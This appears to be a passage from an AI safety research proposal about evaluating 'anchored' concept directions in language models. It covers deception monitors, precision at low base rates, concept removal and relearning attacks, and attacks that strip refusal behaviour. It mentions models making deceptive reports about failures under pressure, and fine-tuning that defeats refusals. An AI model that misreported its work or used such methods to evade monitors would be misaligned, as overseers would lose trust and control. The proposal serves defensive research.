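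Researchers could train pairs of models on the same text in the same order, with an anchor in only one model of each pair. At each checkpoint, they would read the anchored direction in that model and fit a probe to the other using the same labels. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* distinguishes between fixed probes, continually updated probes and probes retrained from scratch, and all three would be useful here. The comparison should continue through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, after the anchoring terms have stopped.

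To test whether the reading can reveal a new capability, researchers could withhold all Perl from the first half of training. Throughout training, they would track the reading on a fixed set of prompts and the model's success at writing Perl. If the reading was high before the model had seen any Perl, or stayed flat as the model's Perl programs began to work, it would be a poor measure of the capability.

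Another necessary baseline is a classifier that uses only the words of a prompt. Tsatsos found that probes for harmful requests beat such a classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. On prompts from another source, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the other set. The test prompts for an anchor should therefore come from different sources than its labels.

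### Why most alarms could be false

Even a monitor with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms when the target is rare. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of deceptive messages and flags 1% of honest ones. If one message in 10,000 is deceptive, a million messages contain 100 deceptive ones, of which the monitor catches 95. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest messages, or 9,999. The share of alarms that are correct, called the precision, is

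95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.0094, or about 0.9%

The same monitor looks excellent on a test set in which half the messages are deceptive.

| Deceptive messages | Caught per million | False alarms per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

AUROC would be the same in every row, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends that researchers state their assumed base rate and report precision over a plausible range. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets the alarm threshold using only harmless activity, with a limit based on how many alarms people can review, which researchers can do without knowing how common the misuse is.

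If one message in 10,000 is harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 for half of the alarms to be correct. Even with no false alarms, researchers would need to test a monitor on about 30,000 harmless messages to be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate was below one in 10,000. Few published tests of probes are that large.

A second monitor could check everything the first one flags. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, precision would rise from 0.9% to about 47%. But an anchored reading and a probe on the same activations would probably make many of the same mistakes, so a test should measure how often they are both wrong on the same input.

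Researchers should also choose a pass mark before they see the results. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) required a monitor to catch at least 80% of cases at false-alarm limits of both 5% and 10%. In two test settings, monitors that combined activations with other information had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, but caught only 64% and 72% of cases at the 5% limit. Monitors that rely on anchored concepts could also have high AUROCs and still miss too many cases. For rare deception, even a 5% limit would be far too loose.

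### Testing removal

Fraser's original 2025 proposal on Manifund would measure success in language models by how much their loss increases on text about the suppressed concept. This test is too weak by itself, because Glarou and Jaggi saw a large increase of this kind disappear within a few steps of fine-tuning.

A better test would compare suppression along the anchor with suppression along a direction found in an unanchored model, using the same labels for both. Suppressing random axes in the anchored model would show how much damage any such edit does, but this is a weak control because random axes may carry little information that the model needs. Researchers could also anchor an unrelated concept that is about equally common, such as cooking, and suppress that.

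The skills that removal should spare depend on the target:

- For harmfulness, the model should still recognise danger and answer harmless questions that sound alarming.
- For deception, it should still write fiction, detect other people's lies and keep a user's information private.
- For security knowledge, it should still patch flaws and explain vulnerability reports.

Each test should ask for the target in several formats, such as open, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, because Proud and Fram still found facts in some formats after they had disappeared from others. Researchers would need to decide in advance how much damage to other skills is acceptable.

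Measurements of relearning also need a control. If an attack fails to restore a removed capability, the removal may have been thorough or the attack may have been weak. Proud and Fram skipped the attack on one method because it had failed to restore enough of what a standard method had removed. In another experiment, they varied the attack over five learning rates and four amounts of data, from 8 to 512 examples. An anchored model should be tested over a similar range, alongside a filtered model, which is trained without the target, and a model trained with gradient masks. If the anchored model relearns the target much faster than the filtered model, a large part of the capability has survived.

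Resistance to one attack doesn't guarantee resistance to another. Proud and Fram trained models to keep refusing after an attacker removes the direction for refusal. The models still refused at least 89% of requests under that attack, but eight steps of fine-tuning brought the rate down to 20% or less.

Training new probes at every layer and token can reveal surviving copies of a concept, but a probe can also succeed where no useful representation remains. Every colour in the transformer has its own token, so a probe could learn to identify "red" even in an untrained network. A better test would fit a probe to the other 215 colours and check whether it still predicts red's position among them after suppression. If it does, the model has kept information about how red relates to other colours, though it may not use that information.

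### Testing control against a prompt and fine-tuning

A test of anchoring should extend Wu and colleagues' comparison of vectors and prompts by adding ordinary fine-tuning on the same labelled examples, because developers already use fine-tuning to change behaviour. It should also include suppression of the concept in an unanchored model, so that researchers can tell whether a good result came from placing the concept in advance or from editing activations.

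The inputs should contradict the behaviour that the developer wants:

- For harmfulness, a user could claim to have permission for a cyberattack.
- For sycophancy, a user could insist on a false answer after the model has given the right one.
- For deception, a message could threaten the model with losing future work if it reports a failure.

Zhang and colleagues' tasks already include such threats, and each task has a version without the pressure. But the tasks take an average of 16 turns with realistic software, which is beyond a small language model. Realistic tests of deception may therefore not be possible until Fraser's fourth milestone. They also need a model that deceives often enough for a reduction to be measurable. Claude Opus 5 would be unsuitable because it made no deceptive reports in the runs that Zhang and colleagues' judge could classify.

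For a fair comparison, attackers should know which control they face and get the same number of attempts against each. If they get past suppression as often as they get past an equally helpful fine-tuned model, the anchor has added no protection against users.

To compare helpfulness, researchers should measure general abilities and how often the model refuses harmless requests with each control switched on. Orgad and colleagues' models, for instance, became more likely to refuse harmless questions about personal finance.

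### Many anchors at once

Developers would probably want to anchor harmfulness, deception and several kinds of security knowledge in the same model. Fraser wants to find out how many anchors a network can have before its performance suffers, and how this depends on how similar the concepts are. Colours suit this test because their similarity is known. Researchers could anchor red with cyan, then red with orange, and then more and more colours.

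Anchors can also interfere with each other's readings. In Fraser's transformer, every state has length 1, so the squares of its alignments with perpendicular anchors can't add up to more than 1. A state that is equally aligned with k anchors therefore has an alignment of at most

1/√k

with each, which is 0.71 for two anchors and 0.5 for four. If a developer set alarms at 0.8 using examples of one concept at a time, a state that was equally harmful and deceptive would trigger neither. Researchers should therefore test examples that contain several anchored concepts.

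Placing related anchors closer together would reduce this problem but entangle them more. With 60 degrees between two anchors, a state halfway between them has an alignment of 0.87 with each, which is enough to trigger both alarms. But suppressing one anchor would remove a quarter of the other's squared length. Developers might have to choose between reading related concepts reliably and removing them separately.

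Eight anchors would take up an eighth of the 64 dimensions in Fraser's transformer, but only 0.2% of the 4,096 in Steerling-8B. Experiments on a small network may therefore overstate the damage from adding anchors, although a small network also has fewer concepts to fit around them.

### Model size, labels and training cost

It isn't clear how the number of labels should grow with the training data. Fraser and Wielopolski needed about 83 labels, which covered less than 0.1% of their samples. If a similar number is enough for a language model, labelling a concept would be easy. If the same share is needed, a corpus of a billion passages would need almost 900,000 labels, and some dangerous subjects may not appear in that many passages. Researchers could test this by increasing the training data, first with a fixed number of labels and then with a fixed share.

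Fraser expects the extra computation per training step to be small, but says the colour autoencoders needed long training for such simple networks. Researchers could measure the total extra computation by training models of several sizes with and without anchors and comparing how much computation each needs to reach the same loss. These runs should come closer to full scale than Guide Labs' paired comparisons did. Each size would need several runs, since results varied widely among the 60 colour networks with a reserved axis.

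The third and fourth milestones could also test whether anchors need to be added early in training. Researchers could train one small language model with an anchor from the start, then fine-tune the same anchor into an otherwise identical model that had finished pretraining without it. If the anchor gave equally reliable readings in both models and the concept was equally hard to relearn after removal, developers could skip the expense of anchoring during pretraining. They could also choose new concepts to anchor after an evaluation revealed a problem.
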